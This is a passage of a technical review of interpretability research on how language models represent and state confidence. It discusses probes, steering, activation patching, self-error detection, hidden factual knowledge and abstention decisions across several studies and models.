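If stated confidence were a readout of output probability, the two should vary together. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including their average, their minimum and the first token's probability. Together, these measures explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the layer-40 activation at the line break explained a further 38%.

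They also intervened on the last token before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. Steering, patching and ablation there had no more effect on the rating than at the control position. These results count against a first-order account. They don't exclude every version of it, because the regressions capture only linear relationships and output probability also depends on which of several correct wordings the model chooses.

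A separate evaluation of an answer isn't necessarily more accurate than the answer's output probability. Gemma answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. The average output probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, so it was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The extra 38% of variance shows that stated confidence depends on something besides output probability, but this could include tendencies unrelated to the truth, such as rating answers on certain subjects too highly.

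Later work by the first author supports this reading. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) took stated confidence from four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, and removed the part that output probability could predict. The remainder predicted correctness about as well as chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49 over eight combinations of model and question set. It was better at predicting whether the model would later keep its answer or replace it with "I don't know", with an AUROC of 0.64. The same group had already studied that decision in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

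In Gemma 4, a probe just after the answer predicted that later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Some gap is expected because the model's activations produce the decision, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model. Still, Kumaran interprets stated confidence as mainly a readiness to commit to the answer, which would explain how a rating can come from a real internal state and yet predict correctness only moderately well. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that both kinds of confidence coexist: the difference between the answers' logits supports the choice, and stated confidence may add a second-stage evaluation.

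### Other prompts and models

Kumaran and colleagues found the same pattern when Gemma gave a number from 0 to 100, and in the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In both, the effects at the line break came in earlier layers than those at the colon. Steering had a weaker effect in Qwen, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.65. Gemma's results on mathematics problems were similar, but on MMLU's multiple-choice questions the swaps produced only a trend that was not statistically significant.

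Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers, differed in one respect. Ablating the line break had no effect, although ablating the colon did, and patching and swapping at the line break still changed the rating. Probes could also read the coming rating from the reasoning text. The signal grew stronger along the text, and at the last token it was about as strong as at the line break. So the line break holds enough information to change the rating, but the model doesn't depend on it, probably because the reasoning contains the same information. Magistral chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time, which left little variation to study.

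The experiments also kept the wording of each prompt fixed, so they don't explain why Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation between the confidence that Qwen2.5 models gave as a number and as a label. If both formats draw on one stored assessment, they should agree more closely, unless most of the assessment is lost when the model turns it into words.

### What patching can establish

Several common methods of intervening on a network give it activations that it would never produce by itself, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Some of the resulting changes are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, so the experiment produces the expected behaviour by the wrong mechanism.

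*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an early example. Suppose one part of an activation varies between prompts but doesn't affect the output, and another part could affect the output but never varies. Patching along a direction that mixes the two uses the variation in the first part to change the second, which changes the output. The direction then appears to cause a behaviour, though the model never uses it that way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that copying the whole activation avoids this problem, because the part that never varies has the same value in both runs. The confidence experiments copied whole activations when patching and swapping, so those results are less vulnerable to this problem than the steering results.

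Kumaran and colleagues checked whether their interventions kept activations within the natural range. At layer 25, line-break activations from different questions nearly always had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Activations after patching, ablation and gentle steering had a similarity of 0.999 to the comparison activation. Stronger steering gave similarities of 0.992 and 0.994, which are outside the natural range, although the paper describes all the interventions as within it.

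This check is also too coarse to prove much. If activations for unrelated questions have a similarity of 0.998, the measure mostly reflects what all questions have in common. Mean ablation removes everything specific to the question and still scores 0.999. A better argument is that equally large shifts at the token after the line break didn't change the rating, so the effects are not just a general reaction to disturbance.

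An intervention that keeps activations close to natural ones doesn't necessarily work through a natural mechanism either. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all ordinary test prompts, so Liu and Chen could tell which interventions relied on them. They took the interventions that gave the expected answer on a pronoun task and tested whether an altered activation's distance from natural ones could identify those that had used a planted pathway. Two distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than chance, so the interventions that used a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than the other interventions did.

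In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of relying on abnormal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions did on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen kept the search away from the directions that normally matter.

A further limit applies even when every activation is natural. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that changing one place at a time generally can't reveal how two places work together. Let *Y*(*u*, *v*) be the model's output after change *u* at one place and change *v* at another, with 0 for no change. The effects of the two changes simply add up if

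$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

is zero. Experiments that patch one place at a time never measure *Y*(*u*, *v*). They usually don't measure *Y*(*u*, 0) either, because after a change at the first place the network recomputes the second. Two explanations can therefore agree on all the single patches and disagree about what happens when both places change.

The problem may be small in practice. Kadu and colleagues measured *T* for pairs of attention heads in a well-known circuit of GPT-2 small, and in a typical run it was 2.6% as large as the second head's own effect. But they tested only one circuit in a very small model. The patching, ablation and swap experiments on stated confidence all changed one position at a time, so they show which places carry confidence information but not how those places combine.

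### Whether the same state helps a model notice errors

A second-order evaluation should be able to reject an answer the model has just given. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested this with Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 TriviaQA questions. The model answered each question and rated its confidence. A new prompt then showed it the answer and asked, yes or no, whether it was correct, and a third asked what it now believed the right answer was. This time the prompt did not open by announcing an earlier answer, but it did label the answer as the model's own.

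Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Asking again raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. It was much better at rejecting wrong answers written by GPT-4o, accepting 31% of the plausible ones and 2% of those from an unrelated subject. This difference may arise because Gemma's own errors were on questions it got wrong, while most of the GPT-4o errors were on questions Gemma could answer, so it need not mean that Gemma favours its own answers.

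Output probability predicted Gemma's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.83. Among the wrong answers, output probability barely predicted which ones Gemma would reject, while stated confidence reached an AUROC of about 0.7 and a probe at the line break reached 0.96. The line break comes before the request to check the answer, so the verdict was largely settled before the request. As with the decision to stand by an answer, the probe predicts the model's verdict on its answer, and the model accepts most of its errors.

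In causal tests like the earlier ones, Kumaran and colleagues used *d*′ to measure how well the verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones. A *d*′ of zero means the verdicts carry no information. Corrupting the answer's tokens reduced *d*′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line break at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. But ablating the line break alone had no effect at any layer.

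Ablating two positions together resolves the apparent conflict and shows why Kadu and colleagues' warning matters. At layer 27, ablating the last token of the answer lowered the margin between the logits of "yes" and "no" by 15.4. Ablating the line break alone changed it by at most 0.9 at any layer. Ablating both lowered it by 19.4, so *T* lies between −3.1 and −4.9, and ablating the line break has a much larger effect when the last answer token is also ablated. The two positions seem to hold overlapping copies of the evaluation.

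Kumaran and colleagues also asked whether the line break indicates which errors the model can fix. Gemma changed 856 wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Stated confidence, output probability and the strength of the yes-or-no verdict, used together, were no better than chance at predicting which new answers were right. The probe had an AUROC of 0.61, which is statistically significant but weak.

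The researchers checked whether the probe was just measuring how well Gemma knew each topic. They added the share of 20 sampled answers that were right as a predictor, and the probe still improved the predictions. But the other predictors already had an AUROC of 0.915 in that test, so the test evidently covered a wider and easier set of answers than the 856 changed ones. It doesn't show that the probe's small advantage on those 856 would remain after the same adjustment.

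Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results, with an AUROC of 0.68 for predicting successful corrections. The AUROC rose to 0.86 for Gemma on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. However, Kumaran and colleagues kept only the cases where the right label was "neutral", so a correction succeeded whenever the model switched to "neutral". The probe could therefore score well by detecting which label the model was leaning towards, without any information about whether that label was right.

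## When a model encodes its accuracy but states something else

A model's activations may contain good information about how likely it is to be right while its stated confidence does not reflect that information. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that much of the overconfidence in language models arises because models fail to turn this information into an accurate number. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, mostly in their base versions, on questions from MATH, MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

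### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

The experiment used three prompts. The first asked only for an answer. The second asked the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it could answer correctly, without answering. The third, the joint prompt, asked for the rating and then the answer. For each prompt, Miao and Ungar recorded the activation at the last token, before the model had written anything. They measured the model's accuracy on each question by sampling 50 answers and taking the fraction that were correct. They trained linear probes by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights.

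The most detailed results are for the Qwen2.5-7B base model. At layer 21, the reading of an accuracy probe trained on the answer-only prompt had a correlation of 0.80 with binned accuracy. The average readings for right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart, which would give an AUROC of about 0.91 if both groups were normally distributed with equal variance. On new questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy. A second probe, trained on the rating-only prompt, explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

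The two probes' weights pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the probes were hardly more alike than two random directions.

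Miao and Ungar also computed a confidence direction, by subtracting the average for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence cases, and an accuracy direction in the same way. With the rating-only prompt, the cosine between these two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it was negative throughout, reaching −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model treats the effort of solving a hard problem as a sign of confidence.

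The experiment does not fully support the name. Under the joint prompt, the model gives its rating before its solution, and the activation is recorded before both, so written reasoning could not have contaminated it. At most, the difference came from preparing to solve the problem. The prompts also end in different words, which affects the activation at the last token. The two extreme values, +0.26 and −0.63, come from different layers, so the shift at any single layer may be smaller than the difference between them.

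### Steering the stated number towards the probe's estimate

To control stated confidence, Miao and Ungar asked each question with eleven different instructions, including one telling the model to assume it was probably wrong. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for confidence ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75. Adding the resulting direction to Llama's activations raised its average stated confidence on MATH from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. Directions computed on MATH also worked on the other question sets, though weakly in Qwen. Directions from base models also changed the ratings of the chat versions.

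This is good evidence that the direction can control the number. But comparing different instructions on the same question may mostly capture whether the model was told to be cautious. If the confidence probe was also trained on these prompts, much of what it predicted was unrelated to how well the model could answer. The steering was also strong. In the Llama example, the added vector was three-quarters as long as an average activation. The steering tables include no random directions for comparison.

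The repair combines the accuracy probe with this steering. The probe first estimates the model's chance of being right on question *q*, and a correction fitted on separate questions turns the estimate into a calibrated target $c_q$. Miao and Ungar also measured the average confidence *g*(α) that the model states at each steering strength α. They then chose

$$\alpha_q = g^{-1}(c_q),$$

the strength that on average produces the target. The model stated its confidence 50 times under this steering, and they averaged the results. It answered the question in a separate, unsteered run, so the repair didn't affect its accuracy. These are the results on MATH:

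| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 |

The ECE fell by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6. The Brier scores look unusually low because they compare average confidence with the fraction of correct answers to each question, rather than with whether each individual answer was correct.

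Rescaling the model's stated confidence could produce some of the improvement without access to its activations. A perfect rescaling would lower the Brier score by at least ECE², because the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy is at least the square of the average gap. For Qwen, ECE² is 0.130, almost all of the observed gain of 0.132. For Llama, it is 0.022 out of 0.060, which leaves more room for a real improvement in separating easy questions from hard ones. Miao and Ungar don't report AUROC, which would have helped distinguish that kind of improvement from the effect of rescaling.

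The steering also adds no information about accuracy, because it only makes the model write a number the probe has already produced. Numbers from a different model would have worked the same way. The repair therefore shows that researchers can control stated confidence, but not that the model was failing to express something it knew.

### What perpendicular directions imply

Perpendicular probes can still give correlated predictions. Suppose an activation has just two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The accuracy probe reads only the first feature, so its weights are $w_a=(1,0)$, and the confidence probe reads only the second, so its weights are $w_c=(0,1)$. The cosine between the weights is 0, yet the correlation between the predictions is 0.8. In general it is

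$$\text{corr} = \frac{w_a^\top \Sigma\, w_c}{\sqrt{(w_a^\top \Sigma\, w_a)(w_c^\top \Sigma\, w_c)}},$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This always equals the cosine only if the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, which is rarely true of a language model's activations.

In the example, questions with a high $x_1$ also tend to have a high $x_2$, so taking differences between averages gives a direction proportional to (1, 0.8) for the first signal and (0.8, 1) for the second, with a cosine of 0.98. The two signals therefore look almost identical by this method, although they look unrelated by the probes' directions. This is how Qwen can have a cosine near zero for the probes and +0.26 for the differences between averages. In this two-feature case, a cosine of +0.26 between the difference directions corresponds to a correlation of only 0.13 between the signals, and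 −0.63 to a correlation of −0.35. Real activations have thousands of features, so these conversions are only illustrative.

Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection. They extracted ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence, and found the two sets about as far apart as random ones. This is another comparison of angles, but they also correlated the readings themselves. The strongest correlation between any combination of the first five directions in each set peaked at 0.40 and was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explained variance, and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. The two signals are therefore only weakly related.

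Ghosh and colleagues' direct comparison of signals in other Qwen2.5 models agrees with this. Unscaled stated confidence had almost no correlation with their probe, while the probe matched sampling agreement moderately well in most cases.

Kumaran and colleagues drew a similar conclusion in their work on error detection. They found that the directions for Gemma's verdict on its own answer and for P(IK) were nearly independent, and took this as confirmation that the verdict doesn't just reflect the question's difficulty. The two-feature example applies here too. Their regression is better evidence because it tests predictions rather than angles. Adding the probe to P(IK) and three other predictors raised the AUROC for predicting whether Gemma would change its answer from 0.919 to 0.958.

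Weakly related signals may also be incomplete readings of the same internal state. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, activations just before the answer to a multiple-choice question explained up to 39% of the variance in stated confidence and up to 58% in recalibrated output probability. Most of the variance they explained in one measure was not shared with the other. The paper interprets both measures as partial readouts of a richer state. On this view, the process that produces the stated number may leave out much of the information that predicts success, so a model doesn't need separate systems for accuracy and confidence.

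### Whether the model "knows" its accuracy

A probe can find signs of a coming error that the model has never learned to interpret. Miao and Ungar trained their probe on graded answers, so it learned which activation patterns accompany correct answers. The model never receives those grades. To state the same estimate, it would have to learn which of its many features predict success and how to convert them into a percentage. Its failure to state the estimate is therefore partly a lack of self-knowledge as well as a fault in expression.

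The probe may also be detecting the question's difficulty. Miao and Ungar did not compare it with a predictor that uses only the question's text or another model's activations. That comparison matters most for mathematics, where Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations had no advantage over another model's.

Other models show a similar gap. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes stated confidence that was near chance on questions where probes had an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. But the gap is not universal. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 when the model chose a label and 0.68 when it gave a digit from 0 to 9, so using numbers instead of words doesn't explain the difference.

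Several other differences could explain it. Gemma 3 27B is more than three times as large as the models that Miao and Ungar tested, and it answered trivia questions, while much of their analysis used mathematics. Gemma also rated an answer it could see, using an evaluation stored just after that answer, whereas Miao and Ungar's models had to predict whether they would succeed before trying.

Size probably does not explain everything, because the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B also did better than chance when it rated trivia answers it had already given. The timing of the rating probably matters more, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose stated confidence on mathematics problems was informative only after it had solved them. A simple test would be to ask the three smaller models to rate finished answers.

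### Answers that a model recognises but doesn't give

A related claim is that a model may encode the right answer and still write a wrong one. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied this in base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B by training probes to predict whether an answer was right. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In Mistral's chat version, a probe there had an AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.75 for the best score based on the answer's logits.

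Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy on trivia, mathematics and a test of pronouns. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model usually gave wrong answers or varied between a right answer and a wrong one. Those groups exaggerate the benefit, because switching away from the model's usual answer rarely gives up a correct one when the usual answer is mostly wrong. Still, the overall improvement shows that the activations contained information about correctness that the model's usual answers didn't reflect.

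Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise different kinds of error from a model's activations. The probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 for questions where the sampled answers varied widely, but only 0.59 to 0.67 where the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Cheang and colleagues had similar difficulty detecting wrong answers that come from recall.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition. For a question *q*, let Ω contain every pair of a right answer *a* and a wrong answer *b*, and let *S* be a method of scoring answers. The model's knowledge according to that method is the share of pairs it ranks correctly:

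$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,b)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\bigr].$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a clearly higher *K* than any score based on its token probabilities. Differences in question difficulty can't produce this result, because the answers being compared are all to the same question.

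"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each question had 1,000 sampled answers, plus the true one if it hadn't appeared. A probe on the activations beat every probability-based score in all 12 combinations of model and question type, by 40% on average. The lead was 57% in Gemma but only 14% in Llama, where P(True) closed much of the gap. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct, so Llama could recognise many right answers even when it was unlikely to produce them.

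One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma strongly favoured "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all the wrong answers, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the model's 1,000 sampled answers. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though every sampled answer was wrong.

These cases show recognition, which is easier than recall. The probe reads the model's activations after the researchers have supplied the true answer, so the model doesn't have to retrieve it. The probe may also have learned to prefer ordinary, well-formed answers, because its right training examples were always the model's top choice, while its wrong ones came from more random sampling. The hidden knowledge was also hard to use. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised average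 accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the true answer to the candidates would have raised it to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the answer.

### Wrong answers with a readable correct token

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the right answer in a model's layers before the model had written or read it. They tested eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 PopQA questions and studied cases where the model ranked a wrong first token highest. They called the right first token readable if, in the middle and later layers, it scored above the first tokens of up to eight answers to similar questions.

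A trained probe recovered the right token in 27% to 31% of these failures. A control probe trained on random labels did so in 10% to 15%, close to the one in nine expected from guessing among nine tokens. The difference, 14 to 21 percentage points, is a better estimate of how often training uncovers real information. But the probes only had to rank the right token above answers to other questions, not above the wrong answer that the model prefers.

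Ruscio and Thompson tested what was missing in failures by editing the final activation to support the right token as strongly as it does in the model's typical successes. This put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, while random changes of the same size did so in less than 1%. But the edit uses the known answer and raises its logit directly, so its success doesn't show that the model had stored the fact. When the initial gap between the right token and its strongest rival was similar, the edit worked slightly less often on readable failures than on unreadable ones, so a readable answer was no closer to being output.

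Only 31% to 38% of the complete answers were correct after the edit. A first token such as "John" can begin many names, and the edit doesn't control what follows.

The best evidence that the models had stored some of these facts comes from changes in the prompt. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 cases per model in which one format or instruction produced the right answer and another failed on the same question. They copied the residual stream from the successful run into the failing one about three-quarters of the way through the network. This restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied activation came from a different question. So the models could retrieve these facts, but whether they did depended on the prompt.

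### Readable signals that could not correct errors

A signal can also be readable at places where changing it has no effect. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues could read correctness and stated confidence from the token after the line break, but steering there didn't change the rating. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a readable signal could help correct mistakes in a medical task. The signal concerned danger to a patient, not the model's confidence, but the step from reading a signal to correcting mistakes with it is the same.

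Basu and colleagues gave the models 400 descriptions of patients or messages from patients, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct detected 65 of the hazards (45%), while a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers then tried four kinds of intervention in Qwen and in Steerling-8B, a model that routes part of its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts.

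| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts, Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppressing random concepts, Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Setting hazard features from a sparse autoencoder, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting layer 22 towards detected hazards, Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Shifting layer 23 towards detected hazards, Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

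The concept intervention did no better than a random one, and the autoencoder features changed nothing. The last two rows show each method at its most successful strength. Both methods add the average difference between detected and missed hazards, at neighbouring layers, so they are nearly the same intervention. The better of the two corrected 24% of the missed hazards. The comparison leaves out harmless cases, so it doesn't show how many new false alarms the steering caused.

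The gap between what the model encodes and what it states is probably smaller than the headline figures suggest. Basu and colleagues subtract the 45% detection rate from the AUROC of 98.2% to get a gap of 53 points, but these are different kinds of measure. The detection rate also came from a program that looked for keywords in the model's replies, and a better version of that program raised the rate to 73% without any change to the model.

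Part of the probe's score may also come from writing style. A single doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that recognised only the source of each case would have an AUROC of 0.83, which is lower than the probe's.

The failed autoencoder test is weak evidence too, because Basu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on text from only 400 cases. They acknowledge that a better autoencoder might isolate hazards more effectively.

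Steering changed stated confidence much more reliably than it corrected these medical errors. One reason may be that a confidence rating is a single number with a clear target, while recognising a hazard and writing suitable advice depends on many details. The steering direction in the medical experiment also differed from the one the probe read, with a cosine of 0.50 between them. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. That could work even if the model does not use the signal.

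## Whether internal confidence decides when a model declines to answer

A model could fail to use its confidence, as Basu and colleagues' medical models seem to have left much of their hazard information unused. Declining to answer is a good test of this, because a model that acts on its confidence should decline the questions it is least sure about. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* is the most direct test. Kumaran and four colleagues asked each model the same trivia questions under changing rules. They studied OpenAI's GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of the questions, so the results apply to models that are willing to decline.

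### Four phases

The researchers turned 1,000 questions from SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions. Each had the right answer, a similar wrong answer, a dissimilar one and an unrelated one.

In Phase 1, the model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice, after temperature scaling on 1,000 other questions. They then showed the model its answer and asked it to state its confidence using one of ten labels. Neither prompt mentioned abstaining, so the option to abstain could not have influenced either measure.

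In Phase 2, the researchers repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They advised the model to choose it if no answer was clearly correct, and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. In Phase 3, they used steering to raise or lower the confidence of Gemma, the only one of the four models whose activations they altered. In Phase 4, they stated a confidence threshold in the prompt, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and told the model to abstain if its confidence was lower.

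### What predicted GPT-4o's abstentions

GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in Phase 1. After temperature scaling, its output probability had a reported ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions in Phase 2. The researchers modelled these abstentions as

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\, c),$$

where *c* is the output probability from Phase 1. An increase of 0.1 in *c* lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. They then added other predictors, and the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its similarity to Wikipedia passages that a search returned, or any feature of its topic and wording.

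This is good evidence that abstention follows confidence, but weaker evidence that it follows knowledge. The measure of difficulty was GPT-4o's accuracy on each question over 20 runs with the options shuffled, which for GPT-4o is close to the sampling definition of what a model knows. That accuracy explained very little of the abstentions, and almost nothing once the regression included confidence. So GPT-4o was not simply declining the questions it usually gets wrong.

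The researchers also estimated that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The exact figure for this implicit threshold is doubtful. The published coefficients for the regression on confidence alone are 2.746 and −4.871, which give a threshold of 2.746/4.871, or 56%. Adding difficulty hardly improved the fit, so it should not have moved the threshold by 20 points. The threshold also depends on the prompt. In Kumaran's follow-up study, removing the cautionary wording from a similar abstention prompt cut GPT-4o's abstentions from 72% to 35%.

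### How well the models chose what to decline

GPT-4o abstained on more than half the questions, which raised its accuracy on the rest only from 63.7% to 69.1%. We can compare that gain with an estimate of its accuracy if it had answered only the 43.4% of questions where its output probability was highest.

The estimate depends on which AUROC is right. The reported 0.90 comes from the 1,000 questions that the researchers used to fit the temperature. On the 1,000 questions in the experiment itself, the AUROC was 0.746. Overfitting can't explain such a large gap, because temperature scaling hardly changes the order of the answers. The other three models show a similar gap, so the two sets of figures may measure different things. Perhaps the higher figures come from scoring all four options, including the unrelated ones, which are easy to reject. In Kumaran's follow-up, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.742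 on 2,000 questions, which supports the lower figure.

Suppose that confidence follows a normal distribution for right answers and another of equal width for wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.746 then puts their averages *d* = 0.94 standard deviations apart. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the cut-off *t* that keeps 43.4% of the answers satisfies

$$0.637\,\Phi(d-t) + 0.363\,\Phi(-t) = 0.434.$$

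The solution is *t* ≈ 0.79, which keeps about 56% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones, so about 82% of the kept answers are right. With an AUROC of 0.90, that share would have been about 94%. The table gives the same estimate for all four models, using the AUROC from the experiment's own questions.

| Model | Accuracy, Phase 1 | Abstained, Phase 2 | Accuracy on answered questions | Estimated accuracy of equally many most confident answers |
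|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 60% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 86% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 78% |

(The accuracies on answered questions for Gemma and Qwen follow from the published shares of right and wrong answers. The paper itself gives 60.5% and 73.1%, which don't match those shares.)

Abstaining at random would have left accuracy about the same. The models' own abstentions achieved between 30% and 50% of the accuracy gain that a strict cut-off on output probability would have produced. Their probabilities therefore contained information about errors that wasn't reflected in their decisions to abstain. The estimates are rough, partly because a model could change its answer between phases. GPT-4o's Phase 1 answer was still top-ranked among the four real options on 82% of the questions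 in Phase 2.

The format of the decision seems to matter. In Kumaran's follow-up, where models decided whether to keep an answer they had already given, GPT-4o withheld 65% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. It kept 28% of its answers, and 80% of those were right. By the same method, about 86% would have been right if it had kept its most confident 28%. So GPT-4o came much closer to a strict cut-off when judging a finished answer than when choosing among five options. Gemma 4 31B did not choose well even in this format, withholding 14% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones. Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash, also withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on every benchmark, by 5 to 26 percentage points.

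### What else the decision depends on

Part of the shortfall may arise because stated confidence also influences the decision to abstain. In all four models, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even when the regression included output probability and the other predictors. For GPT-4o in Phase 2, the pseudo-R² was 0.153 with output probability, 0.148 with stated confidence and 0.215 with both. (Pseudo-R² measures how much better a regression fits than a constant guess, and tends to be lower than an ordinary R².) GPT-4o's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.546 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Abstention decisions that rely heavily on it will be less accurate than those based on output probability alone.

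The two confidence measures together leave much of the decision to abstain unexplained. The researchers recorded Gemma's activations just before its Phase 1 answer, when it had seen no option to abstain. After the researchers adjusted for both measures, these activations still predicted its later abstentions with an AUROC of 0.77. Adjusting for difficulty, topic and the spread of probability over the four options made little difference. The researchers leave open what the extra information is, but it doesn't appear to be about correctness. A probe trained on the same activations to detect right answers reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and what it detected beyond the two confidence measures didn't help predict abstention.

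In the follow-up, this tendency became almost all-or-nothing once Gemma 4 had answered. Kumaran projected the activations just after the answer onto the direction that best predicted later abstention. They fell into two distinct groups, the smaller containing 15.7% of the cases, close to the model's abstention rate of 15.3%. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for correctness. A probe predicted the later decision much better after the answer (AUROC 0.94) than at the end of the question (0.68), so most of the signal was not simply a response to the question's wording.

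### Steering abstention in Gemma

Phase 3 tested whether changing the internal state changes the decision. For questions that Gemma had answered correctly in Phase 2, the researchers calculated the margin

$$m = \max_{i \le 4} C_i - C_5,$$

where $C_i$ is the model's probability for option *i* and option 5 is to abstain. They took the difference between the average activations for 25 high-margin and 25 low-margin questions, and steered with it at the last token of the prompt while Gemma worked through 500 other questions.

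Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The added vector was at most 6% as long as a typical activation, so a fairly small change had a large effect.

However, steering did little to help Gemma choose what to decline. When it answered 33.5% of the questions, 59.2% of those answers were right. If it had kept the same share of answers but chosen the most confident ones, about 67% would have been right, by the same estimate as before.

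### Where the effect of steering goes

The researchers used mediation analysis to find out how steering changed the decision. It estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured intermediate step by multiplying the intervention's effect on that step by the step's effect on the outcome, with the other measured steps held constant.

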